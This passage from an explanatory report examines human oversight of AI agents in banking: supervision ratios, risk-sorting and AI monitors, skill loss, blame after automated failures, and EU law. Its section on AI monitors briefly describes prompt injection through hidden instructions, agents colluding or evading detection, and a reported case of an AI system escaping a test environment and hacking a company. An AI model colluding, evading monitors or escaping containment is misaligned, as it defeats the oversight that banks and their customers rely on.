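To check everything, the bank would need 167 people for its 200 agents, which would defeat the purpose of having them. The number of agents that one person can supervise therefore depends on how many actions the bank is willing to leave unchecked:

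agents per supervisor = checks per hour ÷ (actions per agent per hour × share of actions checked)

| Share of actions checked | Agents one supervisor can cover |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 1% | 120 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 |

The FSB's June 2026 draft does not set a number of agents per supervisor, and a general rule seems hard to write because the right number depends on what the agents can do. It may be acceptable for one person to supervise 1,200 agents that only sort documents, but even 12 may be too many if each can empty an account.

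The table also understates how hard the work is, because an action may make sense only if the supervisor knows what came before it. For example, a supervisor can't tell that the agent opened the wrong company's record without knowing which company it was looking for. Checking every action in a 200-action task, at a minute each, takes more than three hours, so in a day a supervisor can check either many actions out of context or a couple of whole tasks.

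The number of people one manager can supervise may be a poor guide to how many AI agents one person can supervise. The FSB's draft guidance encouraged the comparison by suggesting that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea from the final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, and warned instead that "AI agents do not reason like humans", as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports.

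The change seems right. A manager who has watched an employee handle difficult cases well can usually trust them with easier ones, but an agent may fail at something a person would find trivial. An agent's good record can also become outdated. According to the final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. And 200 agents that run on one model will tend to make the same mistakes, although the supervisor can correct them all at once.

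### Sorting the agents' actions by risk

The supervisor can do much better by choosing what to check. Suppose another AI model scores all 10,000 actions and sends the supervisor the 60 it rates riskiest. If 80% of the harmful actions are among those 60, the supervisor sees four harmful actions every five hours, about 133 times as many as with random checks. One in 75 of the actions they check is harmful, which should also make it easier to stay alert.

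But the supervisor runs out of time if the sorting model wrongly flags more than about 0.6% of the harmless actions. The scoring software on the invented desk wrongly flags 1%, which would mean 100 false alerts an hour here.

The sorting model may also miss the same harmful actions as the agents, which is a more serious problem. Suppose half of the harmful actions come from fraudsters who write to the bank in a supplier's name and ask it to change the supplier's account number. The agents treat these letters as routine. The sorting model learned from similar data, so it also treats them as routine and never ranks the resulting account changes among the top 60. The supervisor still catches 80% of the other half, or two harmful actions every five hours, but none of the fraudulent account changes, whereas random checks would have found one about every 333 hours.

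This would not be visible in the supervisor's records, which would show a steady number of harmful actions caught. Anyone who used that number to estimate how often the agents go wrong would be off by more than half.

Setting aside ten of the 60 checks for actions chosen at random would help very little. The supervisor would find a fraudulent account change about every 2,000 hours, more than a working year. Using those ten checks only for account changes would be far better. If the agents make 100 of these an hour, the supervisor would check a tenth of them and find a fraudulent one about every 20 hours. This rule works however the sorting model ranks each letter, but someone has to know that fraudsters often target account changes, and the rule does nothing about kinds of harm that nobody at the bank has thought of.

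Another approach is to check the few actions that have the most reach. The FSB describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, while the fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, but comparing two periods can't show how much of the fall was due to the agent.

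The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* calls this the most hands-on of the FSB's forms of oversight. People are this closely involved only with the rules, and nobody approves each payment that a rule stops. The arrangement is practical because there are far fewer rules than payments, but a mistake in approving a rule does correspondingly more harm.

### AI that monitors AI

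With a sorting model, the supervisor still makes the judgement. A bank could go further and use an AI monitor to read the agents' logs, decide which actions are acceptable and block the rest. The FSB accepts that real-time monitoring by people becomes impractical as the use of agents grows, and that in some cases another AI may have to help. The Asian Banker reports that some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together market regulators, are experimenting with "AI as a judge" of other AI systems.

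The case for an automated monitor is strong when there are many actions and few people to check them. A monitor that caught only one harmful action in ten would still catch about 17 times as many as the supervisor's random checks. It could also check an entire chain of 200 actions and detect that the company in step four was not the importer's supplier. Most importantly, it could stop a payment before it left the bank, which a person reading the log the next day can't do, however skilled they are.

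The main objection is that the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents. If one monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and a second catches 80% of what the first misses, only 4% get past both. But suppose half of the harmful actions are fraudulent account changes, which the agents and both monitors fail to recognize. Even if each monitor still catches 80% of the other harmful actions it checks, 52% of all harmful actions get through. A third monitor with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 50%.

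A bank could buy its monitor from a different developer, but it may have little choice, since the supply of the large models on which such systems depend is highly concentrated, according to the FSB. Different developers may also train their models on much the same material. Deliberate manipulation makes the problem worse, because an agent and its monitor may both obey instructions hidden in a document they read. The FSB also warns that agents may collude with one another or find new ways to evade detection. This worry became less hypothetical in July 2026, when an OpenAI system escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that CNA lists among the reasons for policymakers' concern.

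People have blind spots too, and a supervisor who sees only the agents' summaries will have many of the same ones as the agents. At 10,000 actions an hour, people plainly wouldn't do the monitoring better. But the objection does show that a bank can't use its monitor to find out what the monitor misses. Somebody needs another source of information, such as customers' complaints or tests in which staff try to make an agent break its limits.

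This would change the supervisor's job again. Supervisors would spend less time judging actions and more time deciding how readily the monitor should flag them. Like other threshold setters, they would affect many decisions but lack feedback on the results. The FSB insists that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

### How far banks have gone

Surveys suggest that many financial firms use agents but fewer rely on them. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents in the financial sector said they were actively using agents, according to TechCentral (2026). More than half of those were running pilots, and 23% of all respondents were scaling agents up or transforming their work with them.

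*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on another survey, of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. In that survey, 41% said their organisations used agentic AI, and 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI products to banks, were involved in the research. The two surveys asked different people, so the gap between 52% and 41% is not evidence of a trend.

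Reports from individual banks also describe agent use at an early stage. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours, but its chief analytics officer said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

The job cuts that banks have linked to AI are larger, but the best-known figures are for planned or possible cuts, not completed ones. The Business Times reports that Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and that Nordea plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs. HSBC was only considering cutting about 20,000, on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices.

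AI may not make all of these cuts possible. The head of a Danish finance union said she could see no correlation between Nordea's announcement and what AI can do. A union has an interest in saying so, but the deputy head of the European Banking Federation, which represents employers, also said that predictions of half the workforce becoming redundant did not match what was happening in practice. An analyst at the research firm Forrester pointed out that productivity statistics don't show the boom we should see if AI were replacing many workers.

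The changes firms have completed are easier to find in tasks than in jobs. At a large insurer described by the FSB, front-line staff send the underwriters about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Each assessment used to take the underwriters one to three days. An AI system now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review the draft. Even if nobody lost a job, this matters because new underwriters at the insurer now learn by reading drafts instead of writing them.

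### Fewer cases to learn from

On the invented desk, six analysts each see about 1,730 alerts a month, of which about 67 are real. The work is dull, but they learn from it what an ordinary importer's payments look like. If the agents closed 9,887 of the 10,395 monthly alerts alone, the other 508 would take about 85 hours to review at ten minutes each, so the bank would keep only one analyst.

About 69% of the alerts that reach this analyst are real, compared with 3.8% before. The analyst sees plenty of launderers but hardly any ordinary customers, and the agent has already written up every case. The analyst also checks a sample of the alerts the agents closed, to find the 50 launderers who look ordinary. That requires knowledge the analyst no longer has a chance to acquire.

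The loss is greater for people who have yet to join. Suppose the bank needs four experienced investigators and each stays for eight years. It has to replace one every two years, and if half of its juniors leave before they are ready, it must hire about one junior a year. If it stops hiring juniors, nothing goes wrong at first, because all four investigators are still there. The shortage appears years later, when the bank can't train replacements quickly enough. It could recruit from a competitor, unless its competitors also stopped hiring juniors to save money.

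Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* makes a similar argument and illustrates it with a hypothetical bank that introduces AI agents to sort money-laundering alerts and cuts its experienced investigators. Eighteen months later, the system flags a complex cross-border case with low confidence, and the remaining team, mostly juniors, closes it. Deloitte is a consultancy that advises banks on such matters, but its claim that the best supervisors are often those who understand the manual work fits the experiment in which programmers' knowledge of the language mattered more than their experience with AI agents. Deloitte also cautions that the long-term effect of automation on junior roles is not yet clear.

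### What happened to doctors' skills

Some of the best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians who are used to AI perform worse without it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

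The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed, or the season may have affected the results.

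A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-tested measure than counting those in which a doctor found an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

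The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once people go back to working alone. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little to lose much skill, since using it didn't raise the experienced doctors' detection rate. The trial also can't rule out a modest loss, because its range of plausible effects for experienced doctors overlaps with that of the Polish study.

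The results for the seven less experienced doctors are more relevant to training juniors. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear improvement between the first phase and the last. The AI helped these doctors while they used it, but there is no clear evidence that it taught them anything. By the last phase they also had well over a year more practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did few examinations in that phase.

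The evidence from Norway offers a bank limited reassurance, because all of these doctors kept performing examinations themselves while the AI highlighted areas on the screen. A person who supervises 200 agents may go months without investigating a single customer from start to finish.

### When the agents have to stop

Supervisors need their old skills most when something goes wrong with the agents, but by then they may have had little recent practice. The FSB lists a "kill switch" among the common forms of oversight, which can mean anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the AI to people. In the survey reported by Gibson, 42% of the banks had no defined kill switch for AI models that crossed preset limits, and only 19% monitored their models for drift in real time.

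An off switch is also of little use without people who can take over. If the invented bank turns off its agents, all 10,395 alerts a month return to one analyst, who can handle about 900. If 3.8% of alerts are real, as before, those 900 would include about 35 of the 400 real ones, even if the analyst had forgotten nothing. Regular practice without the agents would keep the analyst's skills fresh, but the bank would still lack the other eleven people needed to handle the rest of the alerts.

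The supervisor might reasonably leave faulty agents running. In the invented example, the agents wrongly close 50 real alerts a month, and they would have to make about seven times as many of these errors before one analyst working alone would miss fewer real alerts.

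## Who is blamed when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

A supervisor who keeps faulty agents running because the alternative is worse may make the right choice and still lose their job over it. After an AI-assisted decision causes harm, an organisation can wrongly put all the blame on the person closest to the decision, who may have had little control over it. It can also make the opposite mistake of holding nobody responsible because everyone involved has an excuse.

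Both can happen in the same case. In another invented version of the loan example, the importer applies for money to buy Christmas stock. The AI again misreads the usual summer dip in sales, but this time the loan officer who reviews the case suspects nothing and accepts the refusal. Without the stock, the importer loses its largest customer.

| Position | What they did | What they knew | What they could have changed |
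|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Trained the model mostly on firms with steady sales | That it had hardly tested seasonal firms, as its manual mentions | The model |
| Model team | Gave the model three months of sales data instead of twelve | The model's average accuracy at this bank | The data |
| Reviewer | Accepted the refusal after six minutes | The score and the reason "falling sales" | This one decision |
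| Manager | Approved the system and set a six-minute target for reviews | That losses on bad loans had fallen | The target, and whether the bank used the system at all |

The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the refusal. If the bank disciplines the reviewer and changes nothing else, the next seasonal business will probably get the same refusal. But if the bank asks all four to explain their part in the decision, it may blame nobody. The vendor put a warning in the manual, the model team met its accuracy target, the reviewer saw nothing that contradicted the recommendation, and the manager relied on the other three.

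### The pilots of Air France Flight 447

Elish (2019) named the first of these failures in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system is blamed when the system fails, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure the plane's airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computer stopped providing its usual protections against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to point it down.

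The design of the cockpit made the mistake harder to correct. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

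French investigators named several causes, including the frozen tubes, feedback from the plane's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. The CNN report that Elish quotes mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the rules encouraged this view of the crash. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much the autopilot flies it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 did not fail, so the only possible failure was human. The bank could similarly reason that if the model met its accuracy target, the reviewer must have made the mistake on the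 importer's loan.

Elish accepts that the crew could have recovered from the stall, and that automation has made flying much safer. Her claims are about how people perceive fault, mainly in the US, not about who is legally liable, although she expects those perceptions to influence the law. She also does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident, before there has been time for such inquiries.

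A few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is, or whether people would have blamed the operator just as much if no machine had been involved.

### Experiments on blame after a handoff

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested the idea on Americans eligible for jury service. In the first experiment, 30 people each read sixteen short reports of accidents in which a car's AI had handed control to the driver before the crash. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

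The average rating was 12.5, about 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint (Cohen's d = 2.54, where 0.8 counts as a large effect). Avery then replaced the AI on the scale with its developers for 30 other people, and with the company that made it for another 30. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so people did not seem to be shifting blame from the AI to its makers.

These figures alone don't show that people blame drivers too much, because nobody knows what the right rating would be. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so it is reasonable to hold that driver mostly responsible.

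Avery's second experiment is more informative because it compares an AI with a person. The 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail for a young Black man at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that an AI had made the recommendation, and half that a human expert had. On a scale where 0 meant the judge was definitely at fault, the average rating was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert.

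The judge did the same thing in both versions, so the nine-point difference must come from replacing the expert with a machine. The effect is modest (d = 0.41) and much smaller than the one for the car. Avery thinks people look for someone capable of moral judgement to blame. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100 and the AI's at 18, and whoever they rated higher tended to get more of the blame.

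In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read about research on why people perform badly when a machine hands over to them. Their average was 49.4, close to an equal split of blame, while the others averaged 38.3, again blaming the judge more. A similar explanation might help a bank's investigators, but Avery's text said outright that handoffs set people up to fail, which nearly gave participants the answer. All these experiments also measured the first impressions of people answering alone, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates.

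*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger studies on bank loans, with 1,801 participants in total. They considered a two-member team that had made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants rated the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person (d = 0.24 to 0.71). This was true even of participants who imagined being the employee, although people usually like to shift blame away from themselves. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and no participant's real job or reputation was at risk.

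People sometimes blame the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to a harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

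In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of that blame moved to the person using the AI or to the victim, rather than to the company that had deployed it. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the explanation, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds. But the result suggests that the bank might also unfairly blame the importer for not mentioning its quiet summers.

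### Overseers with only one option

Outsiders may blame a reviewer who does not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into difficulty ten times, and each time the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but an AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

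Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those with one option felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six options, and those three groups did not detectably differ from one another. Faas and colleagues report a test statistic (H = 98.87, p < 0.001) but no effect size. The statistic implies that the number of options accounted for just over a third of the variation in the ranked answers, which is a large effect.

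The comparison has a weakness, though. People with one option also made better decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI had left them only the correct action. The others had crashed more often through their own choices and may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered. The study also relied on a single question and on participants with little drone experience.

The last round raises another doubt about using people's feelings of responsibility as a guide. No available action would have saved the drone, yet people who could choose between two useless actions felt more responsible than people who had only one. If a bank gave its reviewers several options that hardly mattered, they might feel responsible for outcomes they could not have changed. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

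*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trivial monitoring" for an arrangement in which a person can stop a system but not otherwise influence its output. The term fits the overseers with one option well. They did not hold the drone's developer more responsible than the other groups did, and their ratings of the AI differed only slightly. These overseers therefore felt less responsible themselves without clearly holding anyone else more responsible.

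### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that in certain cases there really is nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for situations where, in words quoted by *The Start Button Problem* (2025), "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. The argument goes roughly like this:

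1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. Systems that learn can cause harms that their makers could not have foreseen and their users could not have controlled.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought that society must either ban such machines or live with the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) recounts how Robert Sparrow later applied the argument to autonomous weapons.

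*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the usual rule for ordinary tools, under which the operator is responsible if a machine works as specified and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. That rule is hard to apply to the importer's loan. The model worked as the vendor described, so the vendor can say it wasn't defective, but nobody at the bank instructed it to refuse seasonal firms.

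Most writers accept the third step, at least for present systems. The first two are harder to assess because "could have known" can refer to a particular mistake or to a kind of mistake. Nobody could have known that the model would refuse this importer in that month, but the model team could easily have known that three months of data would make seasonal firms look as if they were failing. If responsibility requires only that someone could have foreseen this kind of mistake, the refused loan is not a responsibility gap, even though all four have excuses.

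A real gap would require a more unusual mistake. The second step would look plausible if the vendor had tested the model on seasonal firms and the bank had supplied twelve months of data, but the model had still refused the importer because of an odd combination of harmless facts that no reasonable test would have revealed.

### The people who chose to delegate

One reply is that somebody still decided to let a machine make the recommendation. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap "a mirage" that appears only when people treat the AI as partly responsible. On this view, designers answer for how they built the system, deployers for where they use it and the pressure they put on staff, and operators for checking its output.

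A manager can foresee that a system will make errors without predicting each one. If a bank handles 5,000 applications a year and its system wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty, the manager can expect about 100 wrong refusals. The manager can't claim to have had no idea that people would be wrongly refused just because they didn't know which applicants it would be.

However, a manager can be responsible for delegating without deserving blame for every mistake. Suppose the loan officers used to wrongly refuse 200 such applicants, and the bank now also offers a quick appeal. The manager chose well, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for refusing the importer. People who believe in a responsibility gap can answer that a careless loan officer would have deserved blame for the same mistake, so something is lost when nobody does. That loss seems small if fewer people suffer and the bank corrects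 the mistakes it finds. But some victims want someone to blame as well as a remedy, and the importer may not be consoled that fewer applicants are wrongly refused.

The reply can also recreate the moral crumple zone. If operators are always responsible for checking the output, then the reviewer is responsible for the importer's refusal, even though the reviewer had only six minutes and could not see the other nine months of sales. Anyone who rejects the responsibility gap by insisting that somebody must be responsible will be tempted to choose the person nearest the decision. To avoid this, they have to keep the first step of Matthias's argument and hold people responsible only as far as their own control and knowledge went.

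### Whether anyone understood and could act

Under a stricter test, an organisation must be able to trace the system's behaviour to at least one person who understood it and could influence it. This requirement comes from the debate about "meaningful human control", which Chiodo and colleagues describe as a debate over how much influence and awareness people need.

The bank fails this test because no one involved had both the knowledge and the authority needed to prevent the mistake, although together they had enough of each. The vendor understood the weakness but did not decide which businesses the bank would use the model for. The model team could have added the missing months but had looked only at average accuracy. The reviewer could have reversed the refusal but did not know how the model treated seasonal firms. The manager could have stopped the whole system but knew only that losses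 had fallen.

The delegation argument is most useful here because somebody chose that division. The manager is to blame for approving the system without making sure that warnings in the manual reached someone who could act on them, but not for misreading the importer's sales. If the vendor had hidden the weakness when the manager asked, most of the blame would move to the vendor. So most responsibility gaps in an organisation are probably avoidable, and the people who could have avoided them can be held responsible for not doing so. The exceptions are mistakes that careful testing would not have found.

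The bank still can't expect to find one person to blame for every shared decision. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that a group can be responsible for an outcome when no single member is. It also cites a result by Braham and van Hees about procedures that combine group members' judgements on several criteria. If such a procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never splits responsibility into fragments, one person must be making the decision alone. An organisation that wants several people to influence a loan decision will therefore sometimes find responsibility hard to assign.

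### Blame, liability and explanation

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible": causing something, having a duty because of one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. People often assume that whoever caused something is morally responsible for it. All four parties helped to cause the importer's refusal, since it probably would not have happened if any of them had acted differently, but that doesn't make them equally blameworthy. Porter and colleagues also criticise guidance in which NHS England told people investigating harm to patients to avoid the word "cause" because many associate it with blame. They point out that investigators can't understand how a harm happened without talking about its causes.

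Moral blame depends on what each person knew, what they could have done, and how hard that would have been. In the importer's case, the manager and the model team deserve most of it, since either could have found the problem by asking one question about seasonal firms. The vendor deserves some for leaving an important warning in a manual. The reviewer deserves little, unless last year's accounts were in the file and the reviewer didn't check them.

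Legal liability follows different rules, and a company may have to pay for a harm even if none of its employees behaved badly. The patients' contract claim over nH Predict, for example, doesn't depend on which employee was at fault. The law can also hold an individual responsible for reasons other than closeness to the decision, as the UK's Senior Managers Regime does with executives.

Small shifts in blame can have large financial consequences. Nguyen and colleagues explain how American rules differ on this. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury finds the victim 10% at fault, the deployer of an AI system 60% and its developer 30%.

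- If each company pays only its own share, the victim gets $60,000 from the deployer and $30,000 from the developer.
- Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from either company, which helps if the other has no money.
- Under contributory negligence, the victim gets nothing, because any fault at all bars the claim.

Under the last rule, a juror who moves even 1% of the blame from the AI to the victim leaves the victim with no compensation. Legislators can decide some of these questions in advance. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions divides fault in certain discrimination cases between developers and deployers, in proportion to what each did wrong.

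The duty to explain applies even when no one has done anything wrong. The importer may care less about who was at fault than about why the bank refused and what would change the decision. If it learns that the refusal was based on three months of sales, it can send the figures for the other nine. The reviewer can't tell the importer this and can only repeat that its sales were falling, which is true but doesn't help. The bank therefore needs to get the explanation from the model team, even if the reviewer signs the letter.

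Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between assigning responsibility clearly and explaining a system technically, because a person who can intervene at many points in a calculation is easier to hold responsible for the result but makes it harder to predict or reconstruct how that result came about. Their argument concerns a formal model of computation, and a bank could reduce the difficulty by recording what each person changed and why. Such a record would also have shown the importer, and anyone investigating its complaint, that the reviewer had not caused the nine-month gap.

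## Legal duties of human oversight

In the European Union, the importer's right to demand an explanation of the refusal, or to ask a person to reconsider it, depends partly on whether the importer is a company. The main EU rules on automated credit decisions protect natural persons. If the importer trades under her own name, she has rights that a limited company lacks, even if the bank assesses both with the same model, the same three months of sales data and the same six-minute review.

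### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and an annex lists the high-risk uses. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

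- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Those who control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the importer is a sole trader, this last duty might give her a better argument than any about the reviewer, because the bank's model team chose to supply three months of sales when it could have supplied twelve.

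Her complaint about the reviewer would be harder. The reviewer had authority to reverse the refusal and may have been competent, but had only six minutes. Article 26 doesn't mention time, targets or pay. A regulator could argue that six minutes does not amount to "necessary support", and the bank could reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own staff. The question will remain unsettled until an authority or a court decides a case.

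The duty about automation bias is also modest. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, which it could try to do with an on-screen warning. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment had such a warning about their AI, but the AI's bias still affected their choices.

These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU passed in 2026, moved the date for the uses listed in the annex to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system already in use by then is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. This gives lenders a reason to install a system early and to avoid improving it much afterwards. A deployer who breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

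### Credit scoring and fraud detection

The high-risk list includes AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not a bank's monitoring for money laundering. If the invented bank were in the EU, Article 14 would therefore apply to the model that scores private borrowers and sole traders, but not to the software that flagged the £9,000 payment or to the agents that close alerts.

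The practical argument for the exception is that fraudsters move money within minutes, so a bank that waited for a person to approve every block would often be too late. But approval before each decision is only one form of oversight, and Article 14 doesn't require it for credit scoring either. Wrongly freezing an account can also do more harm than refusing a loan, since the account's owner may be unable to pay the rent.

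The exception could also tempt lenders to relabel their models. A lender might describe a model that rejects applicants whose stated income looks too high for their occupation as fraud detection, even though the model also assesses whether people can repay. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as described in its instructions and marketing, so the provider has some influence over which duties apply. Lenders cannot use the Act's separate exemption for listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, because it never covers systems that profile people, and a credit score is a profile of the borrower.

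### When a score is the decision

An older EU law covers many of the same decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

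Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, lenders cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having a clerk approve each refusal. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Since Parliament rewrote Article 22 in 2025, UK law has similarly treated a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

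In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU rejected another argument for avoiding human oversight duties. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely a person is to repay and sells the score to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the bureau how it had reached the score, and it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

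The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require the bureau to explain the score, and the lender would have to explain it without knowing how it was produced. At the invented bank, responsibility was divided in much the same way between the vendor and the reviewer.

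The judgment doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and any percentage would be hard to use. Suppose a model recommends 100 refusals and 97 of them are right. An officer who judged every case independently and correctly would agree with the model 97 times, while one who approved everything unread would agree 100 times. To show that it does not draw strongly on a score, a lender needs evidence of how its officers reach their decisions. Relying on override rates instead would give it a reason to encourage overrides whether or not they are correct.

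In February 2025 the Court gave more detail on what the person can find out. An Austrian had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. They suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The importer wants to know this about its sales, and it could rely on the judgment if it is a sole trader.

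### The right to review of a consumer loan

Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This right applies whether or not a person also took part in the decision, and the lender must tell rejected applicants about it. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages or loans for business purposes. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026.

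The directive's term "involves" is much broader than "solely" in Article 22. A lender may avoid Article 22's duty to offer human intervention by having an officer take a meaningful part in the first decision, but the borrower can still ask for a review under the directive.

How these rules would apply to an EU version of the invented bank shows how uneven their coverage is.

| Decision | AI Act oversight duties | GDPR Article 22 | Consumer credit review |
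|---|---|---|---|
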